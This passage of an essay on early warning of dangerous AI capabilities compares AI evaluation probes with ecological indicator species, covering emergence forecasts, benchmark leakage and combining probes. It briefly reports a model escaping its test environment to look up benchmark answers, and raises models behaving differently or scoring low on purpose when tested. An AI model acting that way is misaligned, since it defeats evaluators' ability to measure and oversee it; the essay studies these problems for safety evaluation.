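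Howe's remedy was to raise the alarm only when the precursor and an early improvement in copying appeared at the same check. This combined signal gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs or in the ten earlier runs without repetition. In ten runs of the second language where copying appeared, the signal correctly ranked all the runs by when copying appeared, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The early improvement alone was also unreliable, giving brief false alarms in two runs.

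The precursor was necessary for copying in both languages, but nearly sufficient only in the first. With only the first language, Howe would have seen no false alarms and would not have known how easily the precursor could fail as a warning.

Howe calls the resulting false-alarm rates "certified", which is too strong. Across the whole project, the appropriate signal gave no false alarms in 33 constructed negative cases, but by the 3/n rule the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. Some of these cases were also very easy, such as the one-layer models, which were far from learning to copy.

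### Blind tests and the 1.19 rule

Before testing new models, Howe also fixed a forecast that copying would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the precursor alarm. The forecast was correct in all ten runs of a wider model whose training text had less repetition, and in nine of ten runs on a new language of the original kind. There were no false alarms in the six negative cases.

The delay between the alarm and the ability did not stay fixed when the training method changed. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights, the delay grew to 2.27 times its former length. Halving the batch size, the amount of text per update, had a similar effect (2.35 times). Either change would lengthen a delay of 975 steps to more than 2,200, far outside the forecast.

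Howe then looked for something that had stayed the same. In 80 runs from all the experiments, the alarm came at a median of 0.843 of the time it took for copying to appear. This gives a simple rule:

alarm time ≈ 0.843 × time of the ability

time of the ability ≈ alarm time ÷ 0.843 ≈ 1.19 × alarm time

Howe had found this rule by searching through completed runs, so it needed testing on new ones. The new forecast was that copying would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. After an alarm at step 5,000, for example, the best guess would be step 5,950, with a range of 5,550 to 6,800. The forecast was correct in all five runs at a learning rate Howe had not used before. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a method that was right only 55% of the time would still get all five right about once in 20 attempts.

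If the rule held for large models, the warning would be short. For an ability that appeared on day 60 of a training run, the alarm would go off on about day 51. Nine days is enough time to pause training, but not to install safeguards that take five months. The alarm would give five months' warning only if the ability appeared almost 32 months into the run.

### Why this does not yet work for dangerous abilities

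Howe's result covers one ability, in small models mostly trained on artificial languages. The previous-token head also appeared before copying in seven series of public models from three families. These models can't be used to test the forecast for individual runs. The five Pythia series, for example, all learned to copy at about the same point in training.

For most dangerous abilities, nobody knows of an internal mechanism like the previous-token head. Howe tried to avoid this problem with signals that required no knowledge of the ability. One seemed to give a lead of 34,200 steps in experiments on grokking, in which a model that has memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule. But it gave false alarms in a new test, and it turned out to be detecting mainly the changes Howe had made to the training. A 2026 paper by Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer derives mathematical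 warning signs of sudden changes during training, but Howe criticises it for reporting neither lead times nor false-alarm rates.

Developers of the largest models lack negative cases, so Howe recommends building a library of smaller training runs in which an ability is blocked, either by removing the training data it requires or by limiting the model's design.

Blocked runs could also test the precursors that experts suggest through Cremer and Whittlestone's method or Apollo Research's lists. For a cybersecurity precursor, the equivalent of Howe's second language would be training that rewards a model for finding flaws in code, for instance to repair them, but never teaches it to carry out an attack. If the alarm went off in most models trained this way, evaluators would know that the skill alone was a poor warning of attacks.

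### Forecasts from smaller models

Howe's alarm can't go off until training has begun. Other researchers try to use smaller models to predict what a large model will be able to do. But small models often score zero on hard tasks, which leaves no trend to extrapolate.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, suspected that many of these zeros came from too few attempts. They let a model keep trying a task until it succeeded, up to about 100,000 times, and divided the number of successes by the number of attempts. They found tiny success rates in small models, which on several tasks rose steadily with size according to this formula:

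P = e^(−c × N^(−α))

P is the chance of success, N is the size of the model, and c and α are constants for the task. As N grows, the negative exponent shrinks towards zero and P approaches 1. Suppose the smallest model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and each doubling in size cuts the exponent by a third:

| Relative size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 10% | 22% |

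An evaluator who tested each model 20 times would probably see no success at the three smallest sizes, and might conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly.

Hu and colleagues used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion, which took only about 2.6 times as much computing power to train. Their best-known prediction, for a programming test, had an error of only 0.05%, but it was the most accurate of four. The least accurate, for a test that involves guessing films from emojis, was 19% too high.

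Some abilities grew faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several circuits that can solve the same task, with a stronger one taking over as models get larger. They warn that an unknown circuit could make a forecast from small models wrong. This is another case of the other-route problem, but it is harder to see because the route is inside the model.

A year later, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on the task itself. This fine-tuning made the ability appear in weaker models, and the more examples they used, the weaker the models could be. By measuring this shift for different numbers of examples, they estimated when the ability would appear with almost no examples. They predicted this successfully on all four of their tests, using models trained with 1.9 to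 4.3 times less computing power than the first model to show the ability.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* greatly extended this range. Instead of extra training, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave the models part of a worked solution, for example by hiding some of its words. On a set of school mathematics problems, models in one series scored close to zero until they had used 10²² training operations. With half of the solution's words visible, models with less than a thousandth of that computing power scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly with both the size of the model and the size of the hint:

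accuracy ≈ S(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

S is an S-shaped curve, C is the logarithm of the computing power, H is the amount of help, and the βs are constants. The full version also has upper and lower limits on accuracy. Because C and H are added, more help has the same effect as a larger model, so the researchers can fit the curve to small models with hints, then set H to zero to predict how a large model will do without hints.

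A forecast that used hints, based on models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, came within 3 percentage points of the 25.9% scored by a model trained with 10²³. A standard forecast from the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

The illustrative growth rate from Anthropic's policy, ninefold in a year, converts these ranges to time:

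| Forecast | Increase in computing power | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 2.6× | 5 months |
| Snell and colleagues | 1.9× to 4.3× | 3.5 to 8 months |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | 1,000× | 38 months |

If delays took up seven months, as in the earlier example of a developer's margin, only the forecast with hints would leave ample time to respond. That forecast is the most promising of the three. Hints could also make easier tasks more useful as probes, because adding hints to a task creates a series of easier versions, each at a measurable distance from the original.

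Both newer methods would be awkward to use for dangerous abilities. Snell and colleagues' method would require training models to do the dangerous task. Hints require a correct solution. The designers of a simulated network already have one, but writing one for a biological weapon would itself be dangerous. The most accurate forecast by van Adrichem and colleagues also relied on a stronger model that had seen the solutions and influenced each word of the smaller models' answers.

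The main comparisons leave out model families in which every member scored zero without hints, because predicting a zero seemed trivial. An appendix includes them. For a warning system, those families are the negative cases, and evaluators would want to know how often the method predicts an ability that then fails to appear.

### When identical models learn at different times

A forecast based on size predicts the same performance for all models of that size, but their performance can differ by chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes many small models trained on addition from different random starting points. When tested on longer numbers than those in their training, models of the same size often fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly. A researcher who trained one model of each size might see a smooth improvement or a sudden jump, depending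 on luck.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to continue a repeated sequence, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, though runs of the same size learned it at quite different times.

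They also tested what was limiting the models. They took the attention patterns from the first saved copy of a model that could do the task and inserted them into the copy saved just before it, which could not. The earlier copy then gave the right answer a much higher probability. This is stronger evidence of a cause than Howe's correlation, because the researchers changed the suspected precursor and observed the effect on the ability. But they chose the patterns with the largest effect and inserted them into a copy that was already close to succeeding, so the experiment doesn't show how early those patterns could serve as a warning.

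For induction heads, the training settings alone can give a good estimate. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted this equation:

U = e^13.26 ÷ (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

In the equation, U is the number of updates before induction heads begin to form, B is the number of text passages in each update, and C is the length of each passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens in each update, the equation gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the results for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

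Aoyama and colleagues found that model size made no significant difference to when the heads started to form, which seems to contradict Baherwani and colleagues. The two groups probably measured different events. Baherwani and colleagues dated the first correct answer, which Aoyama and colleagues note comes slightly after the heads start to form. The mechanism may start to form at the same time in models of all sizes but take longer to work in smaller ones. An evaluator who dated only one of these events could draw the wrong conclusion about whether larger models need earlier tests.

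Aoyama and colleagues also looked for conditions in the training text that lead induction heads to form. In the small models they trained on artificial text, the heads did not form, by the paper's main measure, unless each token affected the next and pairs of tokens recurred. When both conditions held and the repeats were frequent and reliable enough, the heads always formed in these models. A developer can check the training text before the first update, so this combination is a rare example of a sufficient condition that gives a long warning.

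## Why indicators stop working

An indicator that was valid when researchers tested it may not stay valid. How long it stays valid is a separate property, stability, which researchers can measure only by retesting. California's maps of dead birds predicted most human cases of West Nile virus in 2005 but only about a quarter the next year.

Suppose a city counts half as many dead crows as last year, although just as many people catch West Nile virus. The indicator may have changed, because the crows have become immune or scarce. The observation may have changed, because fewer people report dead birds. Or the link to the target may have changed, because the virus now reaches people through mosquitoes that seldom bite crows. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, but the count alone can't distinguish them.

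### Animals that tolerate the poison

For *Proximity to agriculture is correlated with pesticide tolerance* (2013), Cothran, Brown and Relyea collected newly laid wood frog eggs from nine ponds in Pennsylvania and raised the tadpoles in clean water. They then exposed tadpoles from every pond to the same concentration of chlorpyrifos, a common insecticide. After 48 hours, the share that had died ranged from 6% for one pond to 82% for another. Tadpoles from ponds nearer to farmland survived better, and distance to the nearest field accounted for about half of the variation between ponds (R² = 0.53).

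The most likely explanation is that farm insecticides had killed the more sensitive frogs over many generations. But the evidence is a correlation across nine ponds, and Cothran and colleagues accept that it can't establish the cause. They found no such pattern for the weedkiller Roundup, so any evolved tolerance seems specific to certain poisons.

Anyone who relied on tadpole deaths to detect this insecticide would be most likely to miss it near farms, where it is most likely to be present. Tolerance can also increase within one animal's life. *The contribution of phenotypic plasticity to the evolution of insecticide tolerance* describes similar tests of 15 populations with another insecticide, carbaryl. In four populations, all fairly far from farms, tadpoles previously exposed to carbaryl were more likely to survive a later lethal dose.

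The differences are much larger in *Hyalella azteca*, a small shrimp-like crustacean that laboratories commonly use to test for pollution. For *Unintentional exposure to terrestrial pesticides drives widespread and predictable evolution of resistance* (2018), Major, Weston and colleagues collected these animals from 16 Californian waterways. The median LC50 for one pyrethroid insecticide was 2.1 nanograms per litre in animals from waterways where they expected little pyrethroid use, and 391 where they expected heavy use. Resistance had evolved independently at least six times.

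Resistant animals can make polluted water look safe. *The G119S ace‐1 mutation confers adaptive organophosphate resistance in a nontarget amphipod* (Major, Weston and colleagues, 2019) describes a population of the amphipod *Hyalella* thriving in a farm creek whose sediment contained high levels of chlorpyrifos. Resistant animals can also build up more pyrethroid in their bodies and pass it on to the fish that eat them, so plentiful *Hyalella* in such a creek could even be a sign of greater danger to fish.

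### Scarce crows and immune sparrows

New York counties used a density of more than 0.1 dead crows per square mile in a week as an alarm for West Nile virus. *Dead Crow Density and West Nile Virus Monitoring, New York* reports that 148 of 163 patients from 2000 to 2003 lived in counties where the alarm had gone off by the week they fell ill. The alarm failed in Suffolk County in 2002. People there had counted 5,788 dead crows in 2000 and 2,953 in 2001, so there may have been too few crows left to trigger it. Immunity is a less likely explanation, because researchers found antibodies in few living crows.

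Foss and colleagues analysed surveys from California and found that crow numbers there also fell, by 4.94% a year from 2004 to 2019. That rate would cut the population by more than half over the period. Whether Californian crows are becoming immune is still uncertain, but the current strains of the virus kill them readily.

House sparrows and house finches that survive West Nile virus develop antibodies. This immunity also slows the spread of the virus, so a drop in bird deaths would correctly indicate less danger to people. The drop would be misleading if immunity protected the crows that people count while other birds kept infecting mosquitoes.

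### Fewer reports, and different birds elsewhere

Californians reported 223,855 dead birds in 2004–2006 and 19,859 in 2018–2020, a fall of 91%. Reports of dead crows fell by 93%, far more than the decline in crows alone would explain. There was less virus in the later years, but the public had also lost interest, and the number of local agencies collecting birds for testing had dropped from 82 to 53. We can't tell from the reports alone how much each of these contributed to the fall.

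By 2020, mosquitoes had overtaken dead birds as the usual first sign of the virus, mainly because detections in dead birds came later than before. The average first detection in mosquitoes was in week 27 of the year in both 2005 and 2020, while for dead birds it moved from week 24 to week 28. Agencies also tested about one and a half times as many mosquitoes in 2020, which would have helped them find the virus sooner.

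An indicator can also fail when people use it where the original relationship doesn't hold. According to *Sensitivity and specificity of monoclonal and polyclonal immunohistochemical staining*, crows are the most sensitive sentinels for West Nile virus in northern regions, but blue jays are more sensitive in the southern United States. A southern agency that copied a northern programme and collected only crows could miss infections that testing blue jays would have detected.

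Even the same species can indicate different things in different places. *West Nile Virus and High Death Rate in American Crows* attributes 90.5% of the deaths in one tracked population to the virus, but only 47% of the 1,687 dead crows tested in New York State in 2000 were positive. If New York based its alarm level on the tracked population, it would overestimate the amount of virus in the state.

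### How AI tests lose their meaning

The same three causes can affect AI tests, although this comparison is an inference from ecology. A test question stops measuring ability once a model has memorised the answer from its training data. Suppose a model could solve 50% of a test's questions unaided, but 40% of the questions have leaked and it gets all of those right:

score = leaked share + (1 − leaked share) × real ability

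score = 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 70%

Leakage alone would set off an alarm set at 60%. A model can also look up answers during the test. Constantin (2026) mentions in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped a test environment in August to find a benchmark's answers online.

Tests also stop being useful as alarms when every leading model passes. In results published by NIST, the US standards agency, seven models all scored between 85.5% and 90.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their scores on Cybench, a hacking test, ranged from 16.7% to 73.5%. An alarm set at 80% on MMLU-Pro would go off for all seven models. Its detection rate and false-alarm rate would both be 100%, so it could not be used to tell which models were dangerous.

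Scores are harder to interpret when a model has been trained for the test, because practice can improve the real ability as well as the score. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports that Moonshot traced the growth in its model's hacking ability partly to security exercises in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Evaluators would need to know how much of such a gain carries over to attacks unlike the exercises. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

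New tools change a model's test results, as better scaffolding did for GPT-4 Turbo. Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3 gives separate scores with and without tools on several tests. Anzen Research audited K3 in two configurations, and some results differed so much that it warns against relying on a single score. A test result from last year may therefore understate what the same model can do with this year's tools.

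An indicator can stop predicting its target when a model is trained by a different method. Kimi K3 scored close to the leading Western models on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32%, while leading US models averaged 76.2%. An evaluator who predicted K3's hacking ability from its general scores, using the relationship seen in US models, would have greatly overestimated it.

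One possible reason is distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable. The gap in scores fits that accusation but is weak evidence for it, since different training data could produce the same pattern.

### Did the hazard fall with the score?

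In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had deliberately made the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking. It planned to publish the weights, and *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company's aim not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" in open models. Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept the general programming tasks.

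Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. According to Maier, the model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The last column below is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
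|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |

All four scores are whole numbers of tasks out of 21, which would be unlikely in a much larger test, so the test probably had 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it had 21, the removal lowered the score by two tasks, and two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about half the time. With 42 tasks, the same gap in score or a larger one would still arise by chance about a quarter of the time. To show that the ability fell, Moonshot would need to use more tasks or repeat the training.

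Even if the fall was real, an attacker might overcome it by making more attempts. If every attempt is independent and every task equally hard, solving 81% of tasks in three attempts corresponds to a 42.5% chance of success per attempt. Five attempts would then solve 94% of tasks, more than the uncut version solved in three. But the released model may be unable to solve some tasks however often it tries. Scores for both versions after 50 attempts would help show whether more attempts can make up for the fall.

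Attackers can also retrain an open-weight model on the material that Moonshot removed. Evaluators could give both versions the same extra training in hacking and measure how much the released one needs to catch up. If a few hundred examples were enough, removing the material would have done little to reduce the hazard.

The hazard could also have fallen by more than the score suggests. Both versions solved most of the tasks, so the test could show little difference between them. Harder tasks, such as those in ExploitBench, might separate them better. K3 had solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, but TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it failed to run an attacker's code in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine. The strongest models succeeded in 20 on average.

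The most direct test would be to give each version to similar teams, ask them to attack a simulated network, and compare how often they succeed and at what cost. Only Moonshot has the uncut version, so outsiders can't run any of these comparisons without its help. So far there is good evidence that the released model is far better at hacking than K3, but weak evidence that the removal made much difference.

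Removing the data could also make other probes misleading. The model might score much lower on a quiz about hacking terms and techniques, because it has read less about them, but still be able to write attacks using its general programming skill. An evaluator who used the quiz as an early warning would wrongly conclude that the model could not write them.

### Developers can train on the indicator

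The main difference between AI and ecology is that AI developers can see many of the tests and choose what their models learn, whereas polluters rarely breed frogs that tolerate pollution. Developers also have reasons to raise scores on general tests, to attract customers, and to lower scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, to make a model easier to release. This can weaken an indicator even if the developer doesn't cheat, and Moonshot openly published what it had done.

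An AI probe can also stop working much faster than an indicator species. Frogs need generations to evolve tolerance, but a developer can change what a probe's score means in a single training run. Years of good performance are therefore less reassuring for an AI probe than for an indicator species.

Unlike ecologists, who cannot rerun a farm pond's history without the insecticide, developers can train a model with and without a particular kind of data and compare the results.

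### Repairs and their costs

Ecologists can guard against evolved tolerance by keeping a reference population. The standard laboratory strain of *Hyalella* remains sensitive, with an LC50 between 1.7 and 4.9 nanograms per litre in the tests Major and colleagues report. Researchers can also put animals in the water they want to test, as *Overcoming water quality effects in biological monitoring* describes for farm streams in Ontario. If those animals came from a sensitive strain, their deaths would reveal an insecticide that the local animals tolerate.

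The AI counterpart would be to rerun each test on one old model with fixed weights. If its score rises, the tools or the scoring must have changed. This takes little compute, but it can't show whether newer models have memorised the answers.

Evaluators can check for leakage or narrow practice by keeping some tasks private and comparing scores on the public and private sets. A large gap suggests one of these problems, provided the two sets are equally hard. Outsiders can't easily check private tasks for errors, and the tasks may not stay private if evaluators run them on the developer's own servers. Splitting a test also makes the score on each part less precise. With 100 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, but with 50 tasks it is about 14.

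Replacing tests on a schedule limits the damage from leakage and saturation but interrupts the record of results. Moonshot reported K3's programming ability on version 2.1 of a test called Terminal-Bench and K3.1 Pro's on version 4.0, so the difference between the two scores does not measure progress. A new test also has no history of false alarms, so evaluators have to collect negative cases again. Replacing a quarter of the tasks at a time would preserve some continuity, but old tasks would stay in use for longer.

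Evaluators also need to recalibrate after a change in training method by measuring again how the probe relates to the target capability. Howe's forecasts for small models failed when the learning rate changed, and there is little reason to expect forecasts for large models to be more robust. Recalibration could take months because it requires new models both with and without the target capability. Until it is finished, a lower alarm threshold would be safer, though it would cause more false alarms.

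Some repairs are much simpler. In 2020, one Californian county began accepting birds that had been dead for up to 48 hours instead of 24. This partly made up for the fall in reports, though no rule change could make up for a shortage of crows. The county tested 28 birds that year, up from 12 the year before, and the old rule would have excluded 12 of the 28.

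## Selecting a set of probes

A single probe can leak into training data, miss an unusual route to the target capability or stop working when developers change their methods. Several probes give some protection, provided they don't all fail together. Ecologists have published criteria for choosing indicators, and many of these criteria make sense for AI.

### Which ecological criteria carry over

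Landres and colleagues ended their critique of indicator species with eight recommendations for people who had to use them anyway. Their recommendations were about wildlife, so the judgments about AI in this table are inferences from the reasons they gave.

| Recommendation | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| State the goal and how to tell when it has been met | Unchanged | Without a defined event, nobody can tell whether an alarm was right |
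| Use indicators only when direct measurement is impossible | With a change | A direct test may be possible but give no advance warning |
| Choose indicators by explicit criteria that fit the goal | Unchanged | Evaluators may otherwise choose whatever tests they already have |
| Include every species that meets the criteria | Fails | Anyone can write thousands of similar tasks, and near-copies add little information |
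| Know the indicator's biology in detail | With a change | For most AI abilities nobody knows the mechanism, so evaluators need training experiments instead |
| Identify subjective judgements | Unchanged | Someone still has to choose the pass mark |
| Submit the design to outside review | With a change | Published tasks can leak into training data, so reviewers need to see them in private |
| Develop a monitoring strategy that allows for natural variation and the wider landscape | With a change | Scores vary between attempts and training runs, but landscapes have no clear AI counterpart |

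The rule about including every species fails for AI, but it is meant to solve a real problem, which is that agencies may swap one species for another to save money or effort. US Fish and Wildlife Service guidelines let assessors rank species partly by how much habitat data was available, which favours well-studied species over more sensitive ones. An AI evaluator who picked a benchmark because many models already had scores on it would make the same mistake. A better safeguard for AI is to decide how to choose between similar tasks before seeing any scores.

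Dale and Beyeler (2001) built on this work in *Challenges in the development and use of ecological indicators* and proposed eight criteria for the indicators themselves. The judgments about AI are again inferences.

| Criterion | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to measure | Unchanged | Evaluators can run a cheap test more often, which shortens the delay in noticing an alarm |
| Sensitive to stress | With a change | The probe has to respond to a gain in capability, and it can't do so once every model passes |
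| Responds predictably | With a change | The response may be predictable only for one training method |
| Changes before the system does | Unchanged | A probe without lead time is no use as a warning |
| Predicts changes that managers can avert | With a change | People may be able to prevent the harm but not the capability |
| The set covers the main environmental gradients | With a change | The set should cover the known routes to the target instead |
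| Has a well-documented response to disturbance and to change over time | Fails | Models usually outgrow a test before it has a long record |
| Varies little for other reasons | With a change | Repeating a test reduces variation between attempts but not between training runs |

Dale and Beyeler's best example is a cyanobacterium, *Oscillatoria rubescens*. By 1955, treated sewage from Seattle supplied more than half of the phosphorus entering Lake Washington. The phosphorus fed huge blooms of cyanobacteria, which harmed the fish and clouded the water. The blooms ended after the authorities diverted the sewage to Puget Sound, and ecologists now treat the species as a sign that a lake is about to deteriorate. It is easy to measure, it appears before the worst damage, and managers can act on it. But we can't tell from one lake how often the species gives a false alarm.

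They also describe seabird populations as an indicator that varied too much. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, people collected more than 30,000 oiled birds, but seabird populations fluctuate so widely that ecologists had difficulty distinguishing those in the spill area from those elsewhere.

Their criterion that managers must be able to avert the change seems too strict. They give volcanoes and hurricanes as examples of events that nobody can prevent, but a hurricane warning is still useful because people can leave. A hospital can't stop a company from building a model that is good at hacking, but with enough notice it can patch its software. For AI, it should be enough that someone can reduce the harm.

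Carignan and Villard (2002), in *Selecting Indicator Species to Monitor Ecological Integrity*, accept that indicator species are contentious but think they can be useful if ecologists include many species with different life histories, choose them using good data from the region, and carefully separate real signals from unrelated fluctuations. AI probes should likewise require different skills. The counterpart of a region is probably a training method, because a relationship that holds for one developer's models may not hold for another's. The advice about fluctuations applies to AI unchanged, since better tools can raise a score.

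### Measuring the target directly

Landres and colleagues would prefer people to avoid indicators where they can, and agree with two other ecologists who call indicators a "fall-back position". Even for pollutants, where they think indicators are justified, they suspect that measuring the chemical directly is often cheaper and more accurate.

Some indicators have failed in ways that support this view. *A new framework for selecting environmental surrogates* (Lindenmayer, Pierson and colleagues, 2015) describes a freshwater mussel from eastern Australia. Early research suggested that testing the mussels would be a much cheaper way to monitor heavy metals in rivers. Later work found that the amounts of zinc, iron and manganese in the mussels did not reflect the amounts in the water, because the mussels had ways of avoiding the metals. If an AI model deliberately did badly on a test, the results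 would be misleading for a similar reason.

Doctors used to take irregular heartbeats as a sign of a patient's risk of death. The drugs encainide and flecainide made heartbeats more regular, but they tripled the death rate. If developers train a model to score lower on a probe, the lower score could be just as misleading.

Medical researchers use substitute outcomes, such as blood pressure to predict the risk of stroke, when observing the real outcome would be impractical or unethical. Barton, Pierson and colleagues argue in *Learning from clinical medicine to improve the use of surrogates in ecology* that ecologists should adopt the medical standard of proof. Researchers must show that the substitute and the outcome are correlated and that a treatment's effect on the substitute predicts its effect on the outcome, then repeat the test in other places and at other times. For AI, the treatment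 would be a change in training, and evaluators would check whether it moved the probe score and the target capability in the same direction and by a predictable amount.

Some direct tests of AI, such as releasing a real pathogen, are too dangerous to run. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) notes that even the most realistic tests often rely on proxies for legal and safety reasons.

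Other direct tests are too slow or expensive to repeat for every model. The laboratory trial with novices took a whole summer, not counting the analysis. By comparison, the Frontier Model Forum estimates that benchmarks take days and tests of specific dangerous skills take up to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying. It suggests running the most realistic simulations periodically instead of for each new model.

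Cyberattack is easier to test directly, because evaluators can use a simulated network, but they still need probes for early warning. The ecologists' rule therefore needs changing for AI. Where they can, evaluators should test directly whether a capability has arrived, and they should use probes to judge how far away it is. Lindenmayer and colleagues similarly suggest that ecological managers might alternate between an indicator and a direct measurement.

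Probes also cost more than they appear to, because developers must pay to find and validate them. Lindenmayer and colleagues add that it is sometimes best to skip monitoring and spend the money on management. If a safeguard costs less than the tests, a developer should simply install it.

### Combining three probes

Suppose evaluators have three probes, each with a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. Suppose also that the probes' errors are independent, so knowing that one probe missed a dangerous model doesn't help predict whether another will. The evaluators could raise the alarm when a model passes at least one probe, at least two, or all three.

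With "any one", a dangerous model escapes only if all three probes miss it:

detection rate = 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

false-alarm rate = 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

With "two of three", either exactly two probes respond, which can happen in three ways, or all of them do:

detection rate = (3 × 0.8² × 0.2) + 0.8³ = 0.896

false-alarm rate = (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) + 0.1³ = 0.028

With "all three", every probe has to respond:

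detection rate = 0.8³ = 0.512

false-alarm rate = 0.1³ = 0.001

The next table applies these rates to the earlier example of 200 training runs, in which the capability appeared in 5% of runs, a false alarm cost $2 million and a miss cost $38 million.

| Rule | Precision | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| One probe alone | 30% | $114 million |
| Any one of three | 16% | $106 million |
| Two of three | 63% | $50 million |
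| All three | 96% | $186 million |

"Two of three" is the only rule here that lowers both error rates compared with a single probe. "All three" has the best precision but the highest loss, because it misses almost half of the dangerous models. Waiting for all three probes also gives the shortest warning, as it does with precursor skills.

Developers can end up with something like an "all three" rule without intending to. The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment, which a developer may run in order: comparing a new model with earlier ones on benchmarks, testing for skills that experts consider bottlenecks, and simulating much of an attack. If the developer stops as soon as one stage seems reassuring, it will identify a dangerous model only if all three stages raise an alarm. If each stage detects 80% of dangerous models and the errors are independent, the chance of that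 is only 51%. The early stages should therefore have low alarm thresholds, and the Forum says that developers may prefer to send too many models for further testing.

Attackers can also use several models, which is another problem with requiring every skill in one model. The Forum gives the example of one model that is good at generating ideas and another that is good at carrying them out. Testing each model alone could miss what they can do together.

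### When probes make the same mistakes

Real probes seldom make fully independent errors. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000), in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*, explain how this affects veterinary tests. If two tests tend to miss the same infected animals, a vet who treats either positive result as a sign of disease gains less from the second test. If they tend to give false alarms for the same healthy animals, requiring two positive results removes fewer false alarms.

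*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives formulas for this. When two tests have the same error rate q, they reduce to:

chance that both are wrong = q² + c

Here c is the covariance, or how much more often the probes are wrong together than they would be if their errors were independent. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, c equals ρ × q × (1 − q). With a correlation of 0.5, two of the probes above would both miss a dangerous model 12% of the time instead of 4%, and both give a false alarm 5.5% of the time instead of 1%.

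In a simple model of three probes, all three give the same result in half of cases and independent results in the other half. This also produces a correlation of 0.5 between each pair.

| Rule | Detection rate, independent | Detection rate, correlated | False-alarm rate, independent | False-alarm rate, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.2% | 89.6% | 27.1% | 18.6% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 84.8% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
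| All three | 51.2% | 65.6% | 0.1% | 5.1% |

Correlation brings every rule closer to the performance of a single probe. This weakens each rule's main advantage, though it isn't harmful in every column. For example, evaluators might choose "all three" for its precision, but correlation would reduce that precision from 96% to 41% at a base rate of 5%.

Probes that tend to miss different models would do even better than independent ones. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* shows that when a positive result on either test counts as a detection, a negative correlation between the tests raises the detection rate. If two probes each missed 20% of dangerous models but never the same ones, together they would catch them all. Lindenmayer and colleagues recommend choosing a set of indicators that are as unrelated as possible, but find that people usually choose whatever is convenient.

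AI tasks that measure one general ability are likely to share errors. For example, repairing a program, explaining unfamiliar code and finding a harmless planted bug all depend heavily on programming skill. Three probes based on these tasks might all give a false alarm for a model that programs well but can't attack a network because it loses track of long tasks. They might also all miss a dangerous model that programs poorly but is good at tricking employees. Poor scaffolding could also lower all three scores at once.

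To compare a new model with earlier ones, the Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broad capabilities. A strong correlation is a reasonable basis for choosing a quick first test, but a poor reason to add a second or third probe. A broad average can also hide a sharp rise in one subject. Landres and colleagues make a similar point about animals with large home ranges, which may adapt to local damage by using other resources.

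Probe scores should be somewhat correlated, because they should all rise as models approach the target capability. It matters more whether the probes are wrong about the same models, which evaluators can check by looking separately at models with and without the capability. Suppose two probes each gave 20 false alarms across 200 models without it. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly flag the same model about twice. If that happened 11 times, the correlation between their false alarms would be 0.5.

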